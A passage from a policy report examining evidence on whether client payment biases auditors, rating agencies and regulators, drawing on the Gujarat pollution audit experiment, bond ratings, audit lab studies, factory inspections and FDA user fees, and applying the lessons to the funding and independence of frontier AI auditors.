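4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

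With a 20% chance of a check on each reading, an auditor's risk of being checked grows with every reading they invent. If the checks were independent, engineers had an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten invented readings.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to check a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know their work there would be checked, and many had been inventing figures. For dust in boiler gases, they reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where they would attract little attention.

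| | Factory hires and pays the auditor | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all eight pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some auditors still understated pollution. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second audited factories under both arrangements. These firms reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement.

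The factories in the reformed group then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The difference depends partly on a few very dirty factories, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

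Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was up to 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. AI developers would also have little to fear from honest audits if the state did nothing about the faults those audits found.

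### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

The Gujarat reform changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and who checked the work, all at the same time. The 80% fall is the combined effect of these changes, so nobody can say how much of it came from ending payment by the factory.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would have worked separately. If a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, a factory could shop for a lenient one. If the state assigned auditors but let them negotiate their fees, the fees might be too low to cover the measurements. If the state raised fees without checking the audits, an auditor could keep the extra money, or share it with the factory, and invent the figures as before.

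Weak evidence suggests that the bonuses and the checks helped make auditors' reports more accurate. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at factories that had hired them directly, perhaps because they realised that engineers could check their readings at any factory. Neither comparison was randomised, so other causes are possible.

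The experiment also differed from the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed for AI. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat fund, so the factories could not cut off its funding. AI developers would pay into the proposed fund themselves and could stop paying.

Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, although they warn that their results may not apply elsewhere. Markets in which the audited party does not hire its auditor directly are rare. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of none, though England's Audit Commission was still appointing auditors for local councils at the time. Most of the other evidence therefore comes from smaller changes in who pays.

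### Credit ratings

A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The two largest American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors for ratings of the same bonds.

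*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

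S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. That reduced a borrower's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found the increase only among bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where S&P or the borrower had more to gain. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in later work by Strobl and Xia, which compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

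Higher ratings may also reflect better information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) explains the same history by suggesting that companies share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. After the switch, agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Companies that these agencies rated more optimistically also went on to earn higher profits.

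Both explanations may be partly right. Private information could matter most for risky companies, so the rise in ratings for weaker bonds fits either explanation. It is less obvious why better information would raise ratings for the bonds with the highest fees.

If the second explanation is right, an AI developer might also be more open with an auditor it pays. A legal right of access could bring the same benefit without the payment.

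Charging investors instead of borrowers for credit ratings doesn't remove the conflict either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings were biased to suit the paying client's investments. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. One suggestion for AI is that insurers pay for audits. An insurer wants an accurate picture of the risk before it sells a policy, but after an accident it might prefer a report that helps it refuse the claim.

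### Experiments that separate choosing from paying

When S&P began charging borrowers, the borrowers also gained bargaining power. Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of payment from the effect of bargaining power. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés had some participants play suppliers and others play auditors. Each supplier was either good or bad, and the auditor saw only unreliable clues about which before giving it a favourable or unfavourable report. The auditor's fee was always 60 tokens, and only who paid it and how the auditor was chosen varied.

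| Supplier's role | Favourable reports, first experiment | Favourable reports, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid the auditor | 74% | 69% |
| Paid an auditor matched at random | 60% | 64% |
| Did neither | 64% | 62% |

In the first experiment, auditors whom the supplier both chose and paid were clearly more lenient, while payment alone made no difference. In the second, chance could explain the overall gaps in the raw figures, and the effect became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, such as gender and generosity.

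The leniency was greatest when it could do the most harm. In the second experiment, auditors chosen by a supplier gave it a favourable report 42% of the time when the clues suggested it was probably bad, compared with 20% or 21% in the other two versions of the experiment.

Suppliers also rewarded leniency. In a survey after the game, 85% of suppliers who could choose their auditor said they preferred one with a record of favourable reports. Auditors who had given such reports more than 80% of the time were hired by the supplier with first pick in 65% of rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors.

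Pensamiento and Valdés conclude that taking away the supplier's choice of auditor might be enough, even if the supplier still pays, which would support central appointment. But they did not test a version in which the supplier chose the auditor without paying, so they can't say whether choice alone causes leniency. The participants who played auditors were also about 20 years old on average and played for six rounds. A professional who hopes for years of fees from a client may care more about who pays.

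An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) simulated a market and varied who could hire and fire the auditor. When investors rather than managers had that power, auditors compromised their independence significantly less often, and the participants as a group earned more.

Taking the choice of auditor away from managers can be harder in a real company. American law now requires a committee of a listed company's board, instead of its managers, to hire the auditor, but *Auditor Hiring Control* presents evidence that managers are still involved. A public body that appointed AI auditors could face the same problem if it asked developers which firms they found acceptable.

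### Do lenient auditors know they are being lenient?

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals often don't notice how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. The paper calls this "moral seduction". An auditor who wants to keep a client might sincerely come to see its doubtful accounts as reasonable.

That paper presented a theory, but some of the same researchers later ran experiments on the question. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people with ties to an interested party made judgements in its favour, even in private when they had a clear incentive to be objective. This suggests that they believed their own judgements.

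Pensamiento and Valdés, by contrast, found that auditors whom a supplier had chosen were no more likely to believe that the supplier was good. They seem to have been returning a favour, because their leniency was concentrated among those who said they felt a strong obligation to the supplier.

The right remedy depends on whether auditors know when their reports are false. A fine can deter an auditor who knows, but it does much less to deter one who sincerely believes the report and so doesn't expect to be fined. When the auditor is sincere, ending the dependence on the client is the better remedy.

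The auditors in Gujarat who recorded measurements they had never taken must have known the readings were false. AI audits will leave auditors more room to deceive themselves. Whether a developer ran a promised test is a matter of fact, but the FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether a client's precautions are good enough.

### Factory inspections

Companies that buy clothes, electronics and toys from overseas factories often hire inspectors to look for child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Sometimes the buyer pays for the inspection and sometimes the factory or its agent does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) compares these arrangements using 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

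Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. Auditors recorded an average of about 6.5 violations when the buyer paid and 5.9 when the factory or its agent paid, a difference of 8%.

This comes closer to isolating the effect of payment than the Gujarat experiment does. All the auditors worked for the same company, and the buyer nearly always decided who would pay, so few factories could have chosen an audit firm for its leniency. The result suggests payment has a small effect of its own, whereas the laboratory experiments found none.

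But the researchers did not randomly assign who paid. Buyers might have asked factories to pay once conditions had improved, although people at the auditing company said that a factory's record did not determine who paid. Nobody repeated the inspections, so the lower count could in principle be the more accurate one.

Other features of an inspection mattered about as much as who paid for it. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, and all-female teams recorded 6% more than all-male ones. Teams recorded about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's training courses instead of two, a bigger difference than the payer made. An independent AI auditor with poorly trained staff could therefore miss more than a well-trained one paid by the developer.

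The average effect can also be small even when a few audits miss disastrous faults. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected labour standard. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Similarly, one serious fault in a frontier AI model could matter far more than the total number of faults in the report.

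### Enron and company accounts

Critics of client-paid audits most often cite Enron, which bought both auditing and consulting from Arthur Andersen. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after. Congress then severely restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*.

Enron illustrates the danger but is poor evidence of how common it is. The case is famous because the audit failed, and accounting firms also sold consulting to many companies whose accounts caused no scandal. To find out whether the fees make auditors lenient, researchers have to compare large numbers of companies.

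A typical study estimates how far the fees each company paid its auditor exceed what a company of that size and type would normally pay. It then looks for signs of flattering accounts, such as profits well above the cash coming in. If consulting fees corrupt auditors, the companies that pay the most should show the most signs.

Many such studies have found little or no connection. Some researchers even think consulting can improve an audit, because the auditor learns more about the client's business.

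These results are weaker evidence of auditors' honesty than they seem. Profits can exceed cash flow for innocent reasons, so the measure is crude and could easily miss a bias as large as the one Jiang and colleagues found in bond ratings. Companies also decide how much consulting to buy. A company whose investors already distrust its accounts may avoid buying any from its auditor, which would leave the companies with the cleanest accounts paying the highest consulting fees.

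Another limit of these studies, which better data would not remove, is that nearly all the auditors were chosen and paid by their clients. Comparing clients that pay more with clients that pay less can show whether the *amount* matters, but not what the same auditors would have reported if someone else had hired them. The Gujarat experiment is especially valuable because it compared auditors' reports under both arrangements.

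After Enron, scholars disagreed about whether to reform auditing further while the evidence was incomplete. Nelson, an accounting researcher, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry was using arguments like Nelson's to protect its income. Their reply is stronger for AI, where the missing data might come only from an accident.

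### Why the effect is larger in some industries

Whether anyone actually checks an auditor's reports appears to matter more than whether the reports can be checked. Auditors in Gujarat reported figures that anybody with the right equipment could check, yet they were the least honest in any of these studies. The regulator thought the audits were useless and barely read them, so it seldom caught anyone.

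Reputation can push auditors toward accuracy or leniency, depending on who wants the report. Investors lose money if they trust an inaccurate rating, so an agency they stop believing will struggle to sell its ratings. Gujarat's factory owners mostly needed a document to send to the regulator, and a firm known for leniency attracted more of them. AI developers could resemble the factory owners if they buy audits only because Illinois requires them, or bond issuers if their customers and insurers read the reports and care about the findings.

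Auditors also have more to lose in some industries than in others. Investors can sue the auditor of a listed company for large sums after a fraud, while a dishonest audit firm in Gujarat risked little more than its certificate. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would be more like the Gujarat auditors, because they could lose their licence but would have little to fear from lawsuits.

The bond-rating studies suggest that a client's importance to the auditor also affects what the auditor reports. AI auditors will have few clients, but the Gujarat audits show that capping the share of income from any one of them would not be enough. An audit team in Gujarat could work for up to 15 factories a year, so it did not have to depend on any single one. But a team that refused to invent figures for one factory could lose the reputation for leniency that attracted the others.

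These conditions make AI audits look more like pollution audits than audits of company accounts. In Illinois the developer will choose its auditor from a small field, and the state will receive a report that the developer has redacted. The ban on fees that depend on an audit's results will stop the crudest form of pressure, but it would have done little in Gujarat, where a factory that disliked an honest report could hire a different firm.

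The Gujarat remedy would also need changes for AI. The engineers there usually returned within two weeks, when a factory was still running much as before. A developer may have altered its model by then, so a second auditor would need a saved copy of the version the first one tested. AI auditors would need longer assignments, because they have to learn how a complicated company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in such cases.

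### Evidence from AI evaluators

No published study appears to compare what AI evaluators report when a developer pays them with what they report when someone else does. Existing contracts would make such a study difficult. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers and evaluators almost always negotiate terms in private, including what the evaluator can see and publish. An outsider who reads a mild report therefore can't tell whether the model was safe, the evaluator was lenient or the contract kept the worst findings out.

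Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluators, think client payment carries a significant risk of "rubber stamping". They see insurers and regulators as promising alternative payers. But they say evidence on these alternatives is limited, and recommend more research rather than any particular payment model.

Comparing paid evaluators with unpaid ones wouldn't settle whether payment changes what they report, because both depend on developers for access to models, as METR does. If that dependence put equal pressure on both, their reports could look the same even though neither was fully independent.

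A trial like Gujarat's isn't practical with so few developers. Researchers could instead plant a serious fault in a model and recruit several dozen teams to audit it. They would tell half the teams that the developer had picked them and might hire them again, and the other half that a public body had assigned them, then count how many in each group reported the fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper in which Rahman recommends testing monitors in roughly this way. The researchers could use an open-weight model, so they wouldn't need any developer's permission, and the results could be ready before Illinois's first audits begin in 2028.

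## Do industry fees bend a public regulator? Drug approval at the FDA

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and since 1992 fees from drug companies have paid for much of the review. When Congress passed the law that introduced these fees, critics argued that it would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

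Researchers have since found fairly good evidence that the deadlines attached to the fees made some approvals riskier. The evidence that the fees themselves made the FDA lenient is much weaker, mainly because nobody has managed to study the fees separately from the deadlines.

### The backlog and the bargain

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70% of new medicines won approval in another country first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Patients waited for treatment while companies' patents ran down. Congress had no easy way to speed up the agency, because cutting its budget to punish delays would have left it with fewer reviewers.

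The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) was a trade in which companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use them to hire reviewers and aim to finish reviews by set dates. Drug companies were not the only ones who wanted this. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, name sick people, especially those with organised advocates, among the intended beneficiaries. So faster approval is not by itself evidence of capture, if capture means that an industry has deliberately turned regulation away from the public interest.

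The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The Chamber puts today's median at 12 months for standard applications and eight months for priority ones, which are for drugs that promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. About 70% of new medicines now win their first approval in the United States.

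The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, gives the act all the credit. But part of the explanation is probably more staff. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

### What companies pay

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the current charges. The federal government's 2027 fiscal year began on October 1, 2026.

| Fee | 2026 | 2027 | When a company owes it |
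|---|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 | When it applies |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 | When it applies |
| Program fee | $442,213 | $416,857 | Every year, for each approved product |

The application fee is a fee for service. The program fee works much more like a levy, because a company owes it even in a year when it has nothing under review. Under the law, program fees should bring in about 80% of the fee revenue, so a year with few new drugs does not badly hurt the FDA's budget. Applications for drugs that treat only rare diseases are free, and a small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application.

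A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. If the FDA rejects it, the company can usually apply again without paying another fee. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the fee buys timely reviews and more reviewers but "does not buy yes" (BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*).

Approving more drugs does not raise the FDA's fee revenue, even though the owner of each approved product then owes a program fee of more than $400,000 a year, because the FDA starts from the revenue it needs and works backwards to the fees. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives the base revenue for 2027 as about $1.5 billion, before adjustments for inflation and other factors. If 80% of that came from program fees, owners would be paying them on about 2,900 products. One more approval would spread the same total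 over 2,901 products, saving the owner of each existing product about $140 a year.

Fees make up about half of the FDA's budget, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. Prescription drug fees alone came to about 21% of the $6.8 billion the FDA requested for 2026. The people who review new drugs depend on these fees far more than the average FDA employee does. Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim, who study drug regulation at Harvard, estimated that fees covered about 80% of those reviewers' salaries in 2018.

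### Goals negotiated with the industry

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry over how much money it will raise and what it will do in return. It sets out its side of the agreement in a "commitment letter", and Congress then passes a law to put the deal into effect.

In its best-known commitments, the FDA promises to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. For most novel drugs, that period now starts 60 days after the company applies, so the targets are 12 and eight months after the application. The Chamber reports the same median approval times, which suggests the FDA still makes many decisions close to the deadline.

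The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 negotiating sessions with industry between November 4, 2025, and January 8, 2026. Over roughly the same period, the agency held three meetings with other stakeholders, including patients, consumer advocates and health professionals. The FDA (2026) held its sixth such meeting in April to give consumer groups an overview of an agreement it had already worked out with the companies. The groups raised concerns about public health outcomes and transparency, and asked for independent researchers to have access to data.

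Seven industry representatives attended a finance session in February. Three worked for the trade associations PhRMA and BIO, and the other four came from Vertex, Eli Lilly, Bayer and Alkermes, which all need FDA approval for their products.

Congress can reject the terms the negotiators agree on, but doing so would be risky. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) notes that everyone involved treats the renewal as a bill that must pass, because the FDA would lose critical funding without it. Legislators therefore use it to make other changes to drug law. They have also included it in larger bills, such as a 2002 law on bioterrorism, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026).

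The FDA's current authority to collect these fees expires on September 30, 2027. In August 2026 the agency published proposed terms for the next five years, and it must send its final recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The proposal keeps the current review goals for new drugs, and both PhRMA and BIO support it, according to Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026).

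The renewal will go to a Democratic-controlled Congress. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, expects it to hold more hearings and give companies more to worry about on drug prices, but also to defend normal procedure at the FDA more firmly.

Some proposed fee changes have little to do with what a review costs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that a company would get half off its application fee if it included data from an early-stage trial in the United States. At current rates, the discount would be worth about $2.3 million. Only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. Both proposals come from the administration's wish to bring drug research to the United States, and they show how easily a fee can be used for other policies.

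### Congress has to keep paying too

Legislators may treat fees as a reason to stop funding the regulator themselves. PDUFA guards against this by setting minimum amounts of public money, called triggers. If Congress provides less than the minimum, or the FDA spends less, the agency can lose the use of its fees.

One kind of trigger concerns how much Congress appropriates to the FDA, and another concerns how much of that money the agency spends on reviewing drugs. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026* reports that the House's proposed budget for 2026 would satisfy the first, but agency staff feared they could meet the second only by cutting work that fees do not pay for. A rule meant to protect drug review could therefore take money from the FDA's other duties.

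Congress also keeps control from year to year, because companies do not have to pay their annual program fees until it passes an appropriations act letting the FDA collect and spend them.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has produced the most influential evidence that PDUFA made drugs less safe. In a 2008 study of new drugs that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004, Carpenter, Avorn and Evan Zucker found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

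The 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues covers a longer period and explains the reasoning more fully. When a deadline approaches, an official can approve a drug now or keep asking questions. Missing the deadline has immediate, visible consequences. Approving a drug too soon may do much more harm, but that harm could take years to appear, and nobody may ever trace it to the rush. One would therefore expect approvals to bunch just before deadlines, and the drugs approved then to do worse.

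To test for bunching, the researchers used data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug that was still waiting. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before PDUFA, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

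Standard drugs are even more informative, because their deadline changed. Under the original 12-month deadline, approvals jumped in the twelfth month. After Congress renewed the act in 1997, the deadline became 10 months, and the jump moved to the tenth. The drop after the deadline was less clear under the shorter limit. Approval was about twice as likely in the tenth month as in the eleventh, but chance could explain the difference.

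The researchers then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, comparing those approved in the two months before a deadline with the rest.

| What happened after approval | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with other drugs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA added a "black-box" warning, its most serious kind | 3.27 times as high | Yes |
| The drug left the market for safety reasons | 6.92 times as high | Yes |
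| The company stopped selling a form of the drug | 1.54 times as high | No |

The pre-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. For rare events, odds are close to risk. If 2% of other drugs had to leave the market, odds 6.92 times as high would mean about 12% of the pre-deadline drugs did.

Hard cases could produce the same pattern. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be waiting when the deadline arrives, and it may turn out to be dangerous however carefully the FDA examines it. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for the disease, whether the drug had priority, how many drugs already treated the condition and how many approvals the company had previously won. They also compared pre-deadline drugs with drugs approved before PDUFA after reviews of similar length, and the result held up. Still, reviewers see warning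 signs in an application that researchers cannot include in a model.

The paper's data from the FDA's advisory committees, its panels of outside experts, suggest that the rush leaves less time for the last stage of a review, when officials settle what the label will warn about and how doctors should manage the risks. A hurried FDA may therefore approve much the same drugs as it would with more time, but with weaker warnings.

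### The FDA's challenge to the data

FDA officials disputed the 2008 study within months. The authors corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. Clark Nardinelli, one of those officials, later co-wrote a reply to the 2012 paper (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*).

So few drugs leave the market for safety reasons that the odds ratio of 6.92 could change a lot if researchers had the wrong approval date for two or three of them, or counted a commercial withdrawal as a safety one. The finding on black-box warnings is less sensitive to such errors because those warnings are more common.

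Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since the officials were defending their agency's decisions and the academics were defending their own earlier work. But the bunching of approvals is easier to establish than the harm, because it requires only application and approval dates. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the FDA began to follow its review goals less strictly in the spring of 2008.

### Did faster approval do more good than harm?

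Ernst Berndt and colleagues reported in 2005 that the share of all new drugs eventually withdrawn for safety reasons did not differ significantly before and after the 1992 PDUFA. This finding is compatible with Carpenter's results. If the FDA used part of its new money to review most drugs better and rushed a minority, the rushed drugs could do worse while the overall withdrawal rate stayed the same.

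Comparing averages can also easily miss a real change. If three drugs in 100 left the market before the act and five in 100 afterwards, that would be a large increase in risk, but no statistical test could distinguish it from chance.

The economist Mary Olson reported in 2008 that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects. This supports Carpenter's general point about haste, although the drugs that the FDA reviews faster may go to sicker patients, who suffer more side effects anyway.

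In a 2008 paper, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under PDUFA had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000 years of life lost. Even their lowest estimate of the benefit was about two and a half times that limit.

That limit covers only drugs that left the market, so it is less extreme than it sounds. A drug that stayed on sale could also have hurt people before it received a late black-box warning. Carpenter and colleagues associate the safety problems in their study with tens of thousands of extra hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths, but they acknowledge that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm.

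For most new drugs, then, patients probably gained from the 1992 bargain. This makes it hard to call the FDA's funding strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation. It could still be weak capture, in which patients could have had nearly all of the extra speed with fewer rushed decisions.

### Money, deadlines and the industry's seat at the table

PDUFA introduced three things that could each have changed the FDA's behaviour:

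- **Money.** Officials might go easier on companies that pay their salaries.
- **Deadlines.** Officials might cut corners to finish on time, whoever pays them.
- **Negotiation.** The industry might use its seat at the table to steer the FDA towards goals that suit companies.

The studies provide the most evidence about deadlines, because a deadline affects drugs differently depending on when they are approved. Every drug in the 2012 safety comparison was approved after the fees began. A drug approved in month 10 and one approved in month 13 came from the same industry, went to the same fee-funded agency and faced goals set through the same kind of negotiation, so none of these factors can easily explain why one did worse than the other. The 1997 deadline change also provides evidence, because the bunching of approvals moved while the fees continued.

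Researchers have no equally good way to measure the effect of the fees. The fees began for the whole agency at the same time as the deadlines, so a comparison of the years before and after 1992, like Berndt's or Philipson's, measures their combined effect, along with the effect of everything else that changed in the 1990s, such as new kinds of drugs. To isolate the effect of the fees, researchers would need an FDA that had deadlines but was funded by taxes.

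The fee exemptions may offer a partial test. Companies pay no application fee for a drug that treats only a rare disease. If payment made reviewers lenient, they should be tougher on those drugs than on others under the same deadline. But rare-disease drugs have small trials and desperate patients, which may affect a reviewer much more than a fee that goes into a shared fund.

The studies also leave out rejected drugs. Carpenter and colleagues could not get consistent data on them, and they point out that rejecting a drug carries much less risk to the FDA's reputation than approving a bad one. Their results cover only when the FDA approved drugs and what happened next, so they cannot show whether fees led the agency to approve drugs it would otherwise have rejected, which is what most people mean when they accuse it of capture.

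Money and deadlines are also more closely linked than the list suggests. No law requires the FDA to meet its review goals, but Carpenter and colleagues argue that it feels pressure to do so because missing them could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees, which it needs to pay its staff. If they are right, the deadlines did damage partly because fees depended on them, and an agency with a secure income might have felt able to miss a few.

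Researchers have not measured how the FDA's negotiations with industry affect drug safety, but the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 suggests that they may shape the agency's agenda. It would fund an outside assessment of how the FDA conducts its first review of each drug. The assessors would study approvals, rejections, missed goals, extensions and communication with companies, and recommend ways to reduce avoidable rejections and delays. Arnold & Porter's summary does not list later safety problems among their subjects. This does not prove capture, because patients also benefit when the FDA avoids a needless rejection. But if consumer groups had helped negotiate the agreement, it might also have required the assessors to count drugs that the FDA should not have approved.

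### Fee-funded staff in the 2025 layoffs

Industry fees don't always protect a regulator from politicians, although people who favour fees often assume they do. In early 2025 the FDA lost about 3,500 staff in cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. Some of them had been doing work that drug companies paid for.

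The companies still owed the fees, and the FDA's fee-funded payroll went up that year. Eglovitch reported in March that the agency, speaking to industry negotiators, had attributed the increase to severance, payments for unused leave, earlier hiring and a large pay rise in 2024. Some former employees were due to receive severance until July 2026.

The industry was angry to learn that its fees had paid part of the severance. At a meeting on February 24, it said that severance was not a proper use of money meant for reviewing drugs, according to minutes published by the FDA (2026). The FDA replied that it had a legal duty to pay and had used the same mix of funds that had covered these employees' salaries. It added that companies would save money overall, because a smaller staff would mean lower fees. The industry noted that it had not asked for the layoffs.

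The proposed agreement would reserve enough fee money to bring staffing back to its 2025 level, with adjustments for the people who left. The FDA could use this money only to hire and keep staff who review drugs. The proposal would lower base revenue by $48.3 million, or about 3%, because the FDA expects to save more on administration than it spends on new posts.

Fees therefore secured the FDA's income but not its workforce. A president who wants a smaller agency can dismiss its staff even when fees pay their salaries. Fees also did not keep the leadership stable. At least ten people held the top jobs at the FDA's two main review centers between the start of 2025 and May 2026, and several biotechnology companies complained that the agency had reversed its earlier advice. Hiring was still slow in November, and the agency had no permanent commissioner.

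The companies wanted the regulator they were paying for to have more staff, because they cannot sell a drug until somebody at the FDA has reviewed it. This is also relevant to the theory of capture, since one would not expect it if payers always preferred a weak overseer.

### What an AI levy could copy or avoid

The FDA fixes the total it will collect in fees before dividing it among the payers, so the agency gains nothing from approving a drug. This approach is worth copying, and New York's cost-recovery levy already has the same advantage.

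A minimum contribution from public funds would suit a regulator with two sources of income, such as a version of the federal testing center CAISI that charged developers and also received an appropriation. But a strict trigger, which cancelled the levy if the appropriation fell at all, could do great damage. If a regulator got $20 million from Congress and $30 million from a levy, a $1 million cut in the appropriation would shrink its budget from $50 million to $19 million. Legislators who value the regulator would be careful not to make that cut, but hostile ones could use it to take away most of the regulator's budget. It would be safer to reduce the levy in proportion, so that a 5% cut in public money also reduced the levy by 5%.

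Legislators should be more careful about copying the deadlines. AI developers will want quick decisions at least as much as drug companies do, and some proposals already include short deadlines. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give a verifier seven days to judge a developer's corrections. If Carpenter is right, the danger will come in the last few days before a deadline, when an assessor who has found something odd has to either report late or soften the report.

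A regulator can have deadlines without making its income depend on them, and it can be allowed to extend them. Under the proposed agreement, the FDA could extend a review once, by three months, when inspectors found faults at the factory that could block approval. An AI tester could have a similar right when a test produced an unexplained result, as long as it published its reasons. Testers would still be under pressure in the most uncertain cases, but less than with a fixed deadline.

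If AI developers pay for a regulator and also negotiate its goals, as drug companies do with the FDA, they will ask for goals they care about, such as fast answers and fewer repeat tests. Officials can easily measure whether they met those goals, but it may take years to find out whether they missed a serious fault. An AI regulator could consult developers about a levy without letting them negotiate its goals. If it did negotiate, it could bring in outside groups before reaching a deal and add at least one goal about mistakes, measured, for example, by the number of serious faults found only after it had cleared a model.

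A levy that expired every five years would also strengthen the developers' position, because the regulator would need a new law each time to keep operating. A permanent levy with a scheduled public review would let legislators correct mistakes without putting the regulator's operation at risk. But legislators may ignore a review, whereas a funding deadline would force them to act.

Drug companies complain when the FDA is short of reviewers because every delay costs them sales. In New York, an AI developer has to register and pay a levy, but it does not need the state's AI office to approve each model, so it loses nothing if the office has too few people to read its safety framework. If the law made developers wait for approval, they would have a reason to want the office well staffed, but also a reason to press for deadlines.

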